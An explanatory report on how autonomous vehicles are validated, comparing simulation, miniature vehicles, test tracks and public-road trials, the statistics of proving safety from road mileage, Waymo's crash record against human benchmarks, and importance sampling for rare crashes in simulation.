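# Simulation, small-scale vehicles and road trials in the validation of autonomous vehicles

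## What does validating an autonomous vehicle involve, and what are the options?

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that can drive itself, with nobody steering, braking or watching the road. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do the driving. Validation is the work of gathering evidence that the ADS drives safely enough, which a company has to do before it sells the vehicle or runs it as a taxi. The evidence can come from simulators, miniature cars in a laboratory, private test tracks and ordinary streets. No single method is at once cheap, repeatable, realistic and harmless, so developers combine them.

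### What the system does

An ADS repeats the same cycle many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with light) measure the surroundings. Perception software detects the road and the objects on it, and localization software estimates where the vehicle is and how it is moving. Planning software then chooses a path and a speed, and control software turns them into steering, throttle and brake commands. The vehicle moves, and the sensors take new readings from its new position.

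In a modular system these steps are separate programs that pass results to one another. If the car brakes late for a pedestrian, an engineer can check whether perception detected the pedestrian late or planning was slow to respond. An end-to-end system replaces some or all of these programs with a neural network trained to turn sensor data into driving commands. It may produce no intermediate results to inspect, so validation relies more on testing the whole vehicle's behaviour.

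Developers design an ADS to work within an operational design domain (ODD), a defined set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions. An ODD might include city streets by day or night, but exclude snow. A scenario is much narrower and describes a road, its conditions and the behaviour of road users over a short time, for use as a test. In one scenario, a van stands at the kerb and a pedestrian steps out from behind it when the car is 15 metres away.

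### What validation has to show

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and real-world trials to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human. The test environments, including virtual ones, must also meet credibility criteria.

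The draft rules require the manufacturer to write a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the ADS can safely perform the entire driving task. They set no simple pass mark. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, contrasts this "safety assurance" approach with one built on explicit performance metrics. A test result therefore counts only if it supports a particular claim in the safety case and the test could have exposed the relevant failure.

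The scenario of a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van can test several claims about a vehicle. Something similar happened in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), in which the US road safety regulator opened an investigation, describes a child running out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school. A driverless car operated by Waymo, a robotaxi company, struck the child, who had minor injuries. Waymo wrote in *A Commitment to Transparency and Road Safety* (2026) that the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. NHTSA is also investigating whether the car should have been more cautious so close to a school at drop-off time. A test can show that a car brakes promptly once a child is visible without showing that it approaches the parked vehicle slowly enough beforehand.

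### Stored recordings and closed loops

The cheapest way to test a driving model is to feed it stored images from an earlier drive and compare its output with what the human driver did. This requires neither a vehicle nor a simulator. A common measure for steering models is the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the difference between the predicted and recorded steering angles across all the images. The test is called open-loop because the model's output doesn't affect the next image.

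Suppose the human driver in the recording slowed down for the parked van, but the model proposes to keep going at full speed. The tester notes an error for that image, but the next image still comes from the human's slower car, so the model's mistake never endangers the pedestrian. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it senses next, so the car would reach the van too fast, whether in a simulator or on a street.

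Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, compared offline testing on stored images with online testing in a closed-loop simulation. They used three steering networks and more than 700 test scenarios, which took around 350 hours of simulation. Every large prediction error on stored images led to a severe safety violation in the closed loop. But many closed-loop violations occurred without a large error on the stored images, because small errors added up and carried the car out of its lane. They also looked for conditions under which offline testing could replace online testing, but found none in which the two agreed with a probability above 71%.

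Those networks are old and only steered, but newer work also finds that path error predicts closed-loop performance poorly. Other open-loop scores look more promising. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for recent driving models. Across seven models, the distance between the predicted and recorded paths had no significant correlation with performance in closed-loop simulation. UniAD, a well-known end-to-end model, had the smallest path error of the seven and the second-worst closed-loop score. An open-loop score based on collisions, staying on the road and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop performance, though that figure rests on only eight models and some ranked differently in the two tests. The model with the best collision-avoidance score ranked third in the open loop but fifth in the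 closed loop, where it lost points for driving too slowly. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from how the tests define good driving, and would remain even if the recordings could react to the vehicle.

Good results on stored recordings do not carry over to emergencies either. In closed-loop tests modelled on the crash scenarios of Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, UniAD collided in 89% of the runs and another model, VAD, in 93%. *LaWanle* (2026), a paper on why leading driving models fail at simple turns, cites these results from other researchers.

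Closed-loop scores also have weaknesses. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), they depend on details of the controller, on the simulator's physics and on chance. Developers still use recordings, which are fast and exactly reproducible, to weed out bad models early.

### The options, in order of physical realism

Closed-loop tests range from pure software to a driverless car in traffic, and most mix real and simulated parts. Common labels such as "vehicle-in-the-loop" do not settle which parts are which. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies, therefore describe each test by six components:

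- scenario: the road and its conditions (a narrower sense than usual, since road users count separately)
- actors: the other road users and what they do
- perception: the sensors and the data they deliver
- localization: the estimate of the vehicle's own position and motion
- actuation: steering, throttle, brakes and the way the vehicle responds
- computer and control: the driving software and the machine that runs it

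Planning is not on the list because it is part of the system under test. Simulating any component can create a reality gap, which is a difference between the results of a simulated test and those of the matching physical one. A simulator that is easier on the car than the real world gives the developer false confidence, while one that is harder, or wrong in some odd way, produces false alarms, and the developer spends time fixing faults that the car does not have.

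In a **software-in-the-loop (SiL)** test, the real driving software runs in a fully simulated vehicle and world. The simulator computes the van, the pedestrian, the camera images, and the car's position and brakes. An engineer can make the pedestrian appear a fraction of a second earlier, or in the rain, and run the scene again. The result depends on how well the simulator draws a half-hidden person and models a braking car.

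Hardware-in-the-loop (HiL) testing feeds simulated inputs to real components, typically the driving computer. The street, the pedestrian and the brakes remain virtual. This gives the developer real timing, which matters a great deal in this scenario. At 17 mph a car covers about 0.76 metres in a tenth of a second. Braking hard on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, it needs only about 0.45 metres to slow from 6 mph to a stop. A tenth of a second of computing delay can therefore determine whether the car stops in time or hits the pedestrian.

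A small-scale vehicle, a miniature car often about a tenth of full size, allows physical testing. A cardboard box can stand in for the van and a small figure for the pedestrian. The camera captures real light, and real motors and tyres respond, but the car's size and weight differ from those of a full-size vehicle. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that running a physical test on such a vehicle does not by itself establish that the results transfer to full-size vehicles.

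Even a physical test on a small car may rely on equipment outside the car. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran several kinds of test on one miniature car and its digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and its surroundings. Motion-capture cameras around the track supplied the car's position, and the driving software ran on a workstation in every test to keep the delays comparable. These aids suited the comparison, but a car on a street has neither. The experiment also shows that the options in this list are only loosely ordered, since the next two work with small cars as well as full-size ones.

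Vehicle-in-the-loop (ViL) testing runs a real vehicle while a simulator supplies all or most of its sensor data. For example, the car may drive across empty tarmac while its software receives images of a simulated van and pedestrian. When the software brakes, the car's physical brakes slow it down. A tracking system measures the car's new position and sends it to the simulator, which generates the next view from there.

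In mixed reality, the car also senses its real surroundings, and the simulator inserts only selected objects into the sensor data. In the miniature-car experiment, software laid the virtual object over the real camera picture. For the depth sensor, it compared the real and virtual distances at each pixel and kept the nearer one. With the camera method, a virtual pedestrian behind a real parked van would show through it unless the simulator also had the van's position and cut away the hidden part. Making the van virtual too avoids this problem but makes the scene less real.

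On a closed track, a private site without public traffic, the van is real and a dummy replaces the pedestrian. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) contains almost exactly this test, with an articulated child dummy that runs out from behind an obstruction. The protocol requires a dry, even surface, no rain or snow, wind below 10 metres per second and no driving towards direct sunlight.

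Such limits make runs comparable but exclude much of what makes streets difficult. The protocol rates emergency braking in human-driven cars and prescribes the car's approach speed. An ADS chooses its own speed, so a developer who used the test unchanged would learn how well the system brakes but not whether it would have slowed down for the van.

On a public road with a safety driver, all six components are real, but the developer no longer controls the scenario. The car may drive for weeks before a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. When one does, the safety driver, a trained person who must take over when the ADS errs, may brake first. This protects the pedestrian, but the recording then doesn't include what the ADS would have done next.

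Removing the safety driver leaves the six components unchanged, but no one on board can then correct a mistake. The Santa Monica car had no safety operator, so the system alone controlled its response from detection to contact. No other test provides evidence as good as this, but it came from a collision that hurt a child. Validation continues after launch, when the UN rules require manufacturers to keep monitoring and reporting how their vehicles perform.

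### The criteria of choice

The options differ on five criteria. Cost covers equipment, staff and time. Repeatability is how closely a test's results match when it is rerun with the same settings. Scale is the number and variety of scenarios a developer can test in a given time, not the size of the vehicle. Risk to others is the danger to bystanders, other road users and test staff. Fidelity is how accurately a test reproduces the real-world properties that matter for the question asked, so the same test can have high fidelity for one question and low fidelity for another. For example, a vehicle-in-the-loop (ViL) test reproduces braking distance well but provides little evidence of whether a camera can detect a child in shadow.

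In *Simulation to Reality*, a survey of test platforms for connected and automated vehicles, Klüner, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) compare three approaches, mainly on realism and cost. Simulation is the cheapest and most flexible, but sensors and vehicle dynamics remain hard to model. Small-scale vehicles cost more than simulation but far less than real cars, allow tests with several vehicles at once, and do little damage when they crash, though their dynamics only approximate those of a full-size car. Full-size vehicles give the most accurate results but require the most money, space and care. According to the survey, researchers typically test on full-size vehicles late, or when the cheaper approaches are not enough. Of the 13 full-size platforms it lists, 12 have a single vehicle. Companies use full-size vehicles more than universities do, so budgets partly explain the pattern.

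The table below extends that comparison to all eight options. Its entries are relative judgements. For options that Klüner and colleagues do not treat separately, the entries follow from which components are real.

| Option | Cost | Repeatability | Scale | Fidelity | Risk to others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software-in-the-loop | Lowest | High, if the simulator itself behaves consistently | Very large | Depends on the models of sensors, road users and vehicle | None |
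| Hardware-in-the-loop | Low to moderate | High | Large, limited by the number of test benches | Adds real computing and timing | Almost none |
| Small-scale vehicle | Low to moderate | Moderate | Moderate, with several vehicles at once | Real sensing and motion at the wrong size | Very low |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop (full-size) | High | Fairly high | Small | Real vehicle motion, mostly simulated sensing | Low on an empty site |
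| Mixed reality (full-size) | High | Fairly high | Small | Real motion and surroundings, virtual hazards | Low on an empty site |
| Closed track | High | Fairly high in controlled conditions | Small | Real vehicle and sensing, staged road users | Low, mainly to staff |
| Public road with a safety driver | High | Very low | Many ordinary situations, few dangerous ones | Complete until the safety driver takes over | Present, reduced by the safety driver |
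| Public road without a safety driver | High | Very low | Grows with the fleet | Complete | Present, with nobody on board to step in |

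## Why can road mileage alone not show that a vehicle is safe before launch?

Serious crashes are too rare for a developer to show that a vehicle is safe before launch just by driving it on public roads and counting crashes, though that would be the most direct method. US drivers cover roughly 90 million miles for each road death, so a test fleet could drive for years without a death and still be more dangerous than the average driver. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research organisation RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles a test fleet would need to drive to demonstrate safety, and concluded that no developer could drive that far before launch.

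### The sum for a spotless record

Suppose that every mile carries the same small probability r of a death, whatever happened in the miles before. The vehicle gets through one mile without a death with probability 1 − r, and through n miles with probability (1 − r)^n, which for a very small r is almost exactly e^(−rn). The tester wants n to be so large that a vehicle with a death rate of r would have only a 5% chance of a spotless record. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives:

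n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 US traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as their benchmark. With that rate, the formula requires about 275 million miles of driving. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The 95% confidence in this result means that a vehicle exactly as dangerous as human drivers would fail the test 95% of the time. It does not mean that a vehicle that passes has a 95% probability of being safer than human drivers. Many safer vehicles would fail too. One with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

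For other outcomes, only the rate r changes. The requirement falls to 3.9 million miles for injuries, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, and to 1.6 million miles for crashes, at 190 reported per 100 million miles. The same 100 cars would cover those 1.6 million miles in about a month. The requirement for deaths is 70 times that for injuries only because injuries are 70 times as common.

### What happens when someone dies

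A large fleet will eventually have a death. If one occurs, the test must cover enough miles that a vehicle with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of one death or none. If m is the number of deaths expected at the human rate, then e^(−m)(1 + m) = 0.05, which gives m = 4.74, or about 435 million miles. Two deaths raise the requirement to about 578 million miles.

The test described so far shows only whether the vehicle's death rate is below the human one. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. The relative error shrinks with the square root of the number of deaths, so this precision requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles.

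For showing that a vehicle is 20% better than human drivers, the RAND report and the later journal version both contain two answers, 5 billion miles and 11 billion. The difference is statistical power, the probability that the test detects an improvement that really exists. At 5 billion miles the power is only 50%, so a vehicle that really is 20% better has even odds of failing. At 11 billion it is 80%. Later accounts often quote only the smaller number. The larger one is the better guide for planning, and Kalra and Paddock use it in their own summary, from which these figures come:

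| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if it matches the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

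Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objected that estimates of billions of miles come from a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. Using an exact method for zero to ten fatal crashes, Young found that fleets in California, the United States and China would need to drive only millions of miles. A fleet in Sweden, where human drivers have far fewer fatal crashes, would need to drive 1.9 billion.

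The objection to RAND's formula is sound. The formula gives about 177 million miles for a vehicle with a death rate 80% below the human one, but the exact calculation requires 275 million even for a vehicle with no deaths. Young's method, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, still requires about 211 million miles without a death at RAND's death rate. Under the stricter exact calculation, the vehicle with the 80% lower rate would have an 87% chance of passing after 578 million miles. Proving a small improvement over human drivers takes billions of miles, and proving a very large one takes hundreds of millions.

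### What Waymo's fleet has shown

Kalra's RAND commentary *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) pointed out that 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six weeks, and that "widespread deployment will be the true test". At the time, no developer was known to have even 100 autonomous cars. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, the critic Phil Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average US driver. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week without a human driver, and at that pace it would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months.

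*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insurance, gives Waymo's driverless total as 170.7 million miles through December 2025. Waymo's March 2026 update compared that record with human drivers in the same areas, and its June update extended it to more than 220 million miles. The total on Waymo's public crash data page, the safety hub, has since reached 271.3 million. The table shows how many fewer crashes the fleet had than the human benchmark predicts, regardless of fault. Each row includes the miles in the earlier rows, so the three results are not independent.

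| Driverless miles | Serious injury or death | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Any reported injury |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 170.7 million, to December 2025 | 92% fewer (35 crashes) | 83% fewer (230) | 82% fewer (544) |
| Over 220 million, to March 2026 | 94% fewer (47) | 82% fewer (305) | 82% fewer (707) |
| 271.3 million, to June 2026 | 95% fewer (55) | 82% fewer (357) | 82% fewer (841) |

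All three overall reductions are statistically significant. In the most severe category, the latest figures imply about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark, and this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Differences in common outcomes can be detected after fewer miles than differences in rare ones, as Waymo's record in Atlanta shows. By March 2026 Waymo had driven 5.4 million miles there, enough to show statistically significant reductions in injury crashes and airbag deployments. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with a serious injury or death over the same distance. Waymo had none, but a fleet no better than human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time.

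No comparison based on deaths alone has reached statistical significance. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for such a test, and it does not report deaths as a separate category. Its total is now close to RAND's threshold of 275 million miles, but that threshold applies only to a fleet with no deaths and is based on a national death rate for all roads and vehicles.

### How the human benchmark is built

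These percentages depend as much on the human crash rate as on Waymo's. Waymo estimates the human rate from police crash records and official mileage figures for the areas where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways.

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate by almost half to compensate. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would shrink to about 74%. Waymo does not make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

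Crash rates also depend on where the cars drive. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and other Waymo researchers, reports that the company's early test areas in San Francisco had fewer crashes per mile than the county average. After the commercial launch, the cars moved into denser districts, and the human crash rate in the places they drove was more than 30% above the average. Comparison with a single citywide figure would have made the early cars look safer than they were and the later ones less safe, so Waymo weights the benchmark by where its cars drive. It cannot yet do the same for time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages.

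Human and fleet crash rates must also use the same unit. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and a fleet's record counts vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing a fleet's rate with the first figure can make the fleet look far worse than it is. Scanlon and colleagues raise the same objection to RAND's benchmark, which counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. The 275 million miles therefore indicate the scale of the problem but are a poor threshold for judging a particular fleet.

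*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent comparison of autonomous vehicles and human drivers by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, rather than estimating how many human crashes go unreported. Only 22% of the crashes met that standard, even counting the doubtful cases. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas.

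The method depends on the researchers' judgement, though at least two of the three had to agree on each case or all three had to discuss it. The results also varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a reduction of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but a rate 4% higher than the human one in Austin. The Austin figure means little, since Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, as Collision Repair Mag noted.

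According to Quartz, which summarised a Los Angeles Times report in July 2026, critics also note that Waymo's cars stay on urban roads mapped in advance, that severe crashes are few, and that much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. The IIHS study partly addresses the last point, but it too relies on mileage that Waymo chose to publish. No national rule requires companies to report their miles, and the other operators release few or no figures. The favourable evidence therefore covers only Waymo and cannot show whether a competitor's vehicle is safe.

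The choice of human drivers is also open to dispute, because the benchmark includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. It can be used to test whether replacing the average driver reduces crashes, which is a reasonable question for public health, but not whether the car matches a sober and attentive driver. Waymo says that nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for such drivers. Comparing the car with human drivers of newer vehicles is easier. In an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, cited in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, injury claims were 92% below those of human drivers overall and 90% below those of drivers in the latest vehicles.

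Injury rates in driverless and human-driven cars are hard to compare because driverless cars often have nobody inside to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that about half of driverless crashes involved a vehicle with no passengers. Injuries occurred in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. When only occupied driverless cars were counted, the figure was 44%, so empty vehicles explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty. Airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did, so empty cars probably account for only a modest part of the reduction in injury crashes per mile.

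### What the miles could show at launch

Nearly all of this evidence came after launch. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. According to Teoh and colleagues, its cars drove only 74,000 miles without a human driver there that year, 70,000 in San Francisco in 2022 and 140,000 in Los Angeles in 2023. By Waymo's current benchmarks, human drivers would average less than one injury crash over any of these distances, so even a perfect record could not have shown that the cars were safer.

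Waymo had many more miles from tests with safety drivers. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, put its total at over 20 million autonomous miles. That would have been more than enough to test the injury rate, but a good record would have reflected the safety drivers as well as the software. Waymo describes its crash comparisons as retrospective and says it uses its safety case to decide whether a release is ready. Its later mileage supports those decisions in hindsight but does not provide the proof before launch that Kalra and Paddock called impractical.

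### A vehicle that keeps changing

The calculations also assume that the risk per mile stays constant. Zhao and colleagues explain that this requires a finished vehicle driving in unchanging conditions. Developers meet neither requirement, since they update the software during testing and extend the ODD to new streets and cities. In *Driving to safety*, the journal version of the RAND study, Kalra and Paddock note that vehicles will improve during testing and that this may mean even more miles are needed, because the technology will have changed by the end of the test.

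If the mileage count restarted with every software update, each release would be replaced long before anyone could measure its death rate. A release that stayed on the road for eight weeks at 4 million miles a week would cover 32 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would be expected to have about 120 injury crashes and 7 crashes with a serious injury or death at Waymo's current benchmarks, and a third of one death at RAND's rate.

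Waymo therefore pools all its driverless miles, which gives more statistical power but can hide a recent change. If the fleet's injury crash rate had doubled over the last 30 million of its 271 million miles, the overall reduction would have fallen only from about 82% to 80%. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that an all-time record does not necessarily describe the version now on the road. They suggest also reporting a rolling window of recent miles, or giving recent miles more weight. Both methods make a deterioration easier to see but widen the error margins, and neither can reveal a fault in an update until vehicles running it have driven enough miles for crashes to occur.

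A change in the ODD raises a similar problem. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities without appreciable snow, and its freeway mileage is still too small for a separate result. A record from Phoenix streets provides some reason for confidence elsewhere, but it does not measure the crash rate on icy roads or at freeway speed.

The human benchmark also changes. The US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and was 1.20 in 2024. At the 2024 rate, RAND's test would require 250 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. That change is small compared with the others, but a test lasting decades would have to account for changes in the benchmark.

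### Can minor crashes serve as an early warning?

If deaths are too rare to count, a developer can count injury crashes instead, which become informative after a few million miles. A car that avoids four out of five injury crashes would probably not be worse than human drivers at avoiding deaths. Waymo's record partly supports this reasoning, since the reduction is larger for serious injuries than for injuries in general.

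Estimating deaths from minor crashes still requires a stable relation between the two, and the one known from human drivers may not hold for driverless cars. Jang compared the types of crash in federal data. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human crashes. Single-vehicle crashes were also much less common. In the more severe rear-end collisions, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front, whereas for human drivers the two are equally common. So a fleet's crash count may reflect other people's driving more than its own. The reduction in crashes also varies by type. Waymo's injury crashes fell by 96% at intersections but by only 48% in front-to-rear collisions.

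The most common crashes are the hardest to compare with those of human drivers. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo had to report, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph, and there is no reliable human figure for such collisions. A vehicle that has few minor collisions could still have a rare but deadly fault, such as failing to detect one unusual kind of obstacle at speed. Waymo guards against a version of the mistake of judging safety by less severe outcomes alone. It counts deaths in its serious-injury category, because a technology that caused few serious injuries but many deaths would otherwise look safe.

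Before launch, developers have often cited an even milder event, the disengagement, in which a safety driver takes over from the software. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in disengagements useful for planning a test programme but unsuitable for safety claims. A fall in takeovers does not show how dangerous the remaining situations would have been if the driver had not intervened.

### Adding evidence from before the road

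RAND's calculation ignores anything known about the vehicle before its first mile. Zhao and colleagues offer a way to use this earlier evidence without assuming too much. The assessor states one belief, for example 90% confidence that the vehicle has met an engineering goal of a death rate one-hundredth that of human drivers. The method then takes the least favourable assumptions consistent with this belief and updates them with the road record.

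If there are no deaths and the human death rate is the one RAND used, their theorem requires about 69 million miles with a prior confidence of 90%. Those miles would give a 95% probability that the vehicle's death rate is below the human rate, which is what most people wrongly take RAND's 95% to mean. With a prior confidence of 50%, the requirement rises to about 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's, and with 10% it is 476 million. The method requires many more miles if deaths occur. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), the conference paper that this work extends, considered a case with 43 deaths, in which the cautious method needed 10 to 20 times as many miles as the others.

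A prior confidence of 95% would remove the need for road miles, so the amount of road testing required depends largely on the evidence for that confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest using simulation and formal checks of the vehicle's simpler safety systems, such as one that stops the vehicle when the main software fails. A developer who cannot show that the simulator predicts what happens on the road cannot justify a prior confidence of 90%, or the shorter road test it would allow.

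## How does simulation make large-scale testing affordable, and how repeatable is it?

Closed-loop simulation can supply much of the evidence a developer needs before road tests, because a simulated crash hurts nobody and tests can run on a thousand computers at once. Simulating ordinary traffic is still a slow way to find crashes. The largest savings come from simulating dangerous situations far more often than they occur in real traffic, then correcting the results for the difference. Repeatability depends on the simulator. Some simulators reproduce a run exactly, but in others a test that passed occasionally ends in a crash when it is repeated unchanged.

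### One time step after another

A closed-loop simulator divides time into short steps, often 0.05 or 0.1 seconds long. In the example of the pedestrian behind the parked van, each step begins with the position and speed of everything in the scene. The simulator computes what the car's sensors would register and passes these data to the ADS, which returns steering, throttle and brake commands. A vehicle model then calculates how the car moves during the step, other models move the pedestrian and the traffic, and the simulator checks for collisions. The next step starts from the new positions. With steps of 0.05 seconds, a car at 17 mph advances 38 centimetres each time.

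Simulated time need not keep pace with real time. In synchronous mode, the simulator waits for the ADS to respond before it moves the scene forward. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn, 2025) gives the example of a slow computer that takes ten seconds to simulate one second of driving and a fast one that takes two. Both should produce the same drive. However, because simulated time stops while the ADS computes, the test misses computing delays that a hardware-in-the-loop test would reveal, unless the tester adds them.

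### What the simulator computes, and from what data

**Traffic simulators** such as the open-source SUMO move many vehicles according to simplified rules and produce no sensor data. The planning software receives the true position of every road user, so perception is not tested. In the van scenario, the tester has to specify when the pedestrian becomes visible, because there is no camera image to determine this. These simulators need recorded traffic to set realistic following distances, speeds and lane changes. Klüner and colleagues note that they typically run on a single machine.

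**Game-engine simulators** also compute what the sensors would measure. One example is CARLA, which runs on Unreal Engine, software made for video games. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) describes CARLA as the de facto standard for closed-loop research. Designers build the streets, vehicles and people as 3D models, and the engine renders them from the car's viewpoint. This requires no recorded drives, although developers need real measurements to check the sensor and vehicle models. Testers can place any object anywhere, as long as someone has built a 3D model of it.

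A simulator's stock of ready-made objects limits what testers can learn from a large number of runs. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven driving models on 17 new kinds of scenario, with unfamiliar obstacles, animals and blocked roads. They paired each altered route with an unaltered one at the same place with the same traffic. On average, the models' success rate was 22.8% lower on the altered routes. When a wall blocked the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it, the four strongest models fell from nearly perfect scores to zero. Millions of runs with CARLA's standard obstacles would not have exposed this weakness.

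**Replay simulators** take the other road users from a recorded drive. The recording must include the movements of every nearby vehicle and pedestrian, tracked by people or software. The car under test moves according to its own commands, unlike in an open-loop test. In the simplest version, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. If the car brakes earlier than the human driver did, the recorded car behind drives into it. The developer can replace the recorded drivers with models that react, but the test then depends on how realistic those models are.

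**Reconstructed scenes** also reproduce the recorded street's appearance in the simulator. An algorithm adjusts a 3D representation until its rendered views match the recorded camera and lidar data. One method, the neural radiance field, stores the scene in a neural network. Another, Gaussian splatting, represents it as a very large number of small coloured blobs. Either can render the street from positions where the recording car never was. UniSim, which the developer Waabi presented in 2023, turns a single recorded drive into a closed-loop simulation with camera and lidar data, and can add, remove or move vehicles. In 2025 the chipmaker NVIDIA brought its reconstruction software, NuRec, to CARLA.

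The developer needs at least one drive past each place, with sensors that recorded it from enough angles. If the sensors never recorded the far side of the parked van, the software has to estimate what it looks like. Images therefore tend to get worse as the simulated car strays from the recorded path, which it does most in an emergency swerve. Lambertenghi and colleagues stress that such an image remains synthetic even when its appearance comes from real measurements.

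**Learned world models** use a neural network to generate the next sensor data from the sensor data so far and the car's next action, without an explicit 3D scene. The network learns to do this from a very large collection of recorded driving. GAIA-2, which the British developer Wayve presented in 2025, generates matching video for several cameras and lets the tester set the weather, the road layout and the positions of other road users. Waymo's World Model, announced in February 2026, builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. It generates both camera and lidar data, including for events that Waymo's cars have never recorded.

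World models offer far more variety than a library of hand-built objects. But a model that only generates images keeps no separate record of where a pedestrian is, so it is harder to tell whether the car hit her or missed by ten centimetres. The number of dangerous scenes it generates is also not a measure of how common they are on the road. Some developers use learned models more narrowly, keeping the simulator's geometry and changing only the look of the images. Gerstenecker and colleagues mention NVIDIA's Cosmos-Transfer as an example.

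### Why more computers are not enough

Simulating natural traffic has the same problem as driving on real roads, which is that crashes are rare. In both cases, the precision of an estimated crash rate depends on the number of crashes observed. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 crashes. If a car crashes in 1 of every 100,000 runs of a scenario, that takes about 10 million runs.

Osikowicz and colleagues ran scenarios in CARLA that took about five minutes each. At that speed, 10 million runs would take one computer 95 years. A thousand computers would finish in 35 days, but the runs would cover only one scenario, and the developer would have to repeat them for the next software release.

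Importance sampling gets the same precision from far fewer runs. The tester makes dangerous behaviour more common in the simulation, then weights each crash to correct for this. If crashes now occur in 1 run in 100 and each counts as 1/1,000 of a crash, the estimated crash rate is still 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. Reaching a 10% error still requires about 100 crashes, but they now occur within 10,000 runs, which one computer can finish in 35 days and a thousand computers in under an hour.

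In general, the estimated crash probability is:

p ≈ (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

xᵢ is everything the surrounding traffic did in run i, and I(xᵢ) is 1 if the car crashed and 0 otherwise. P(xᵢ) is the probability of that behaviour in natural traffic, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the altered simulation. If a pedestrian normally steps out from behind the van once in 1,000 runs, and the tester makes her do so in half of them, a crash with her has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 1/500.

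The method works only if q is above zero for every event in natural traffic that could cause a crash. If the altered simulation never produces a particular kind of crash, the estimate leaves it out, no matter how many runs the tester adds.

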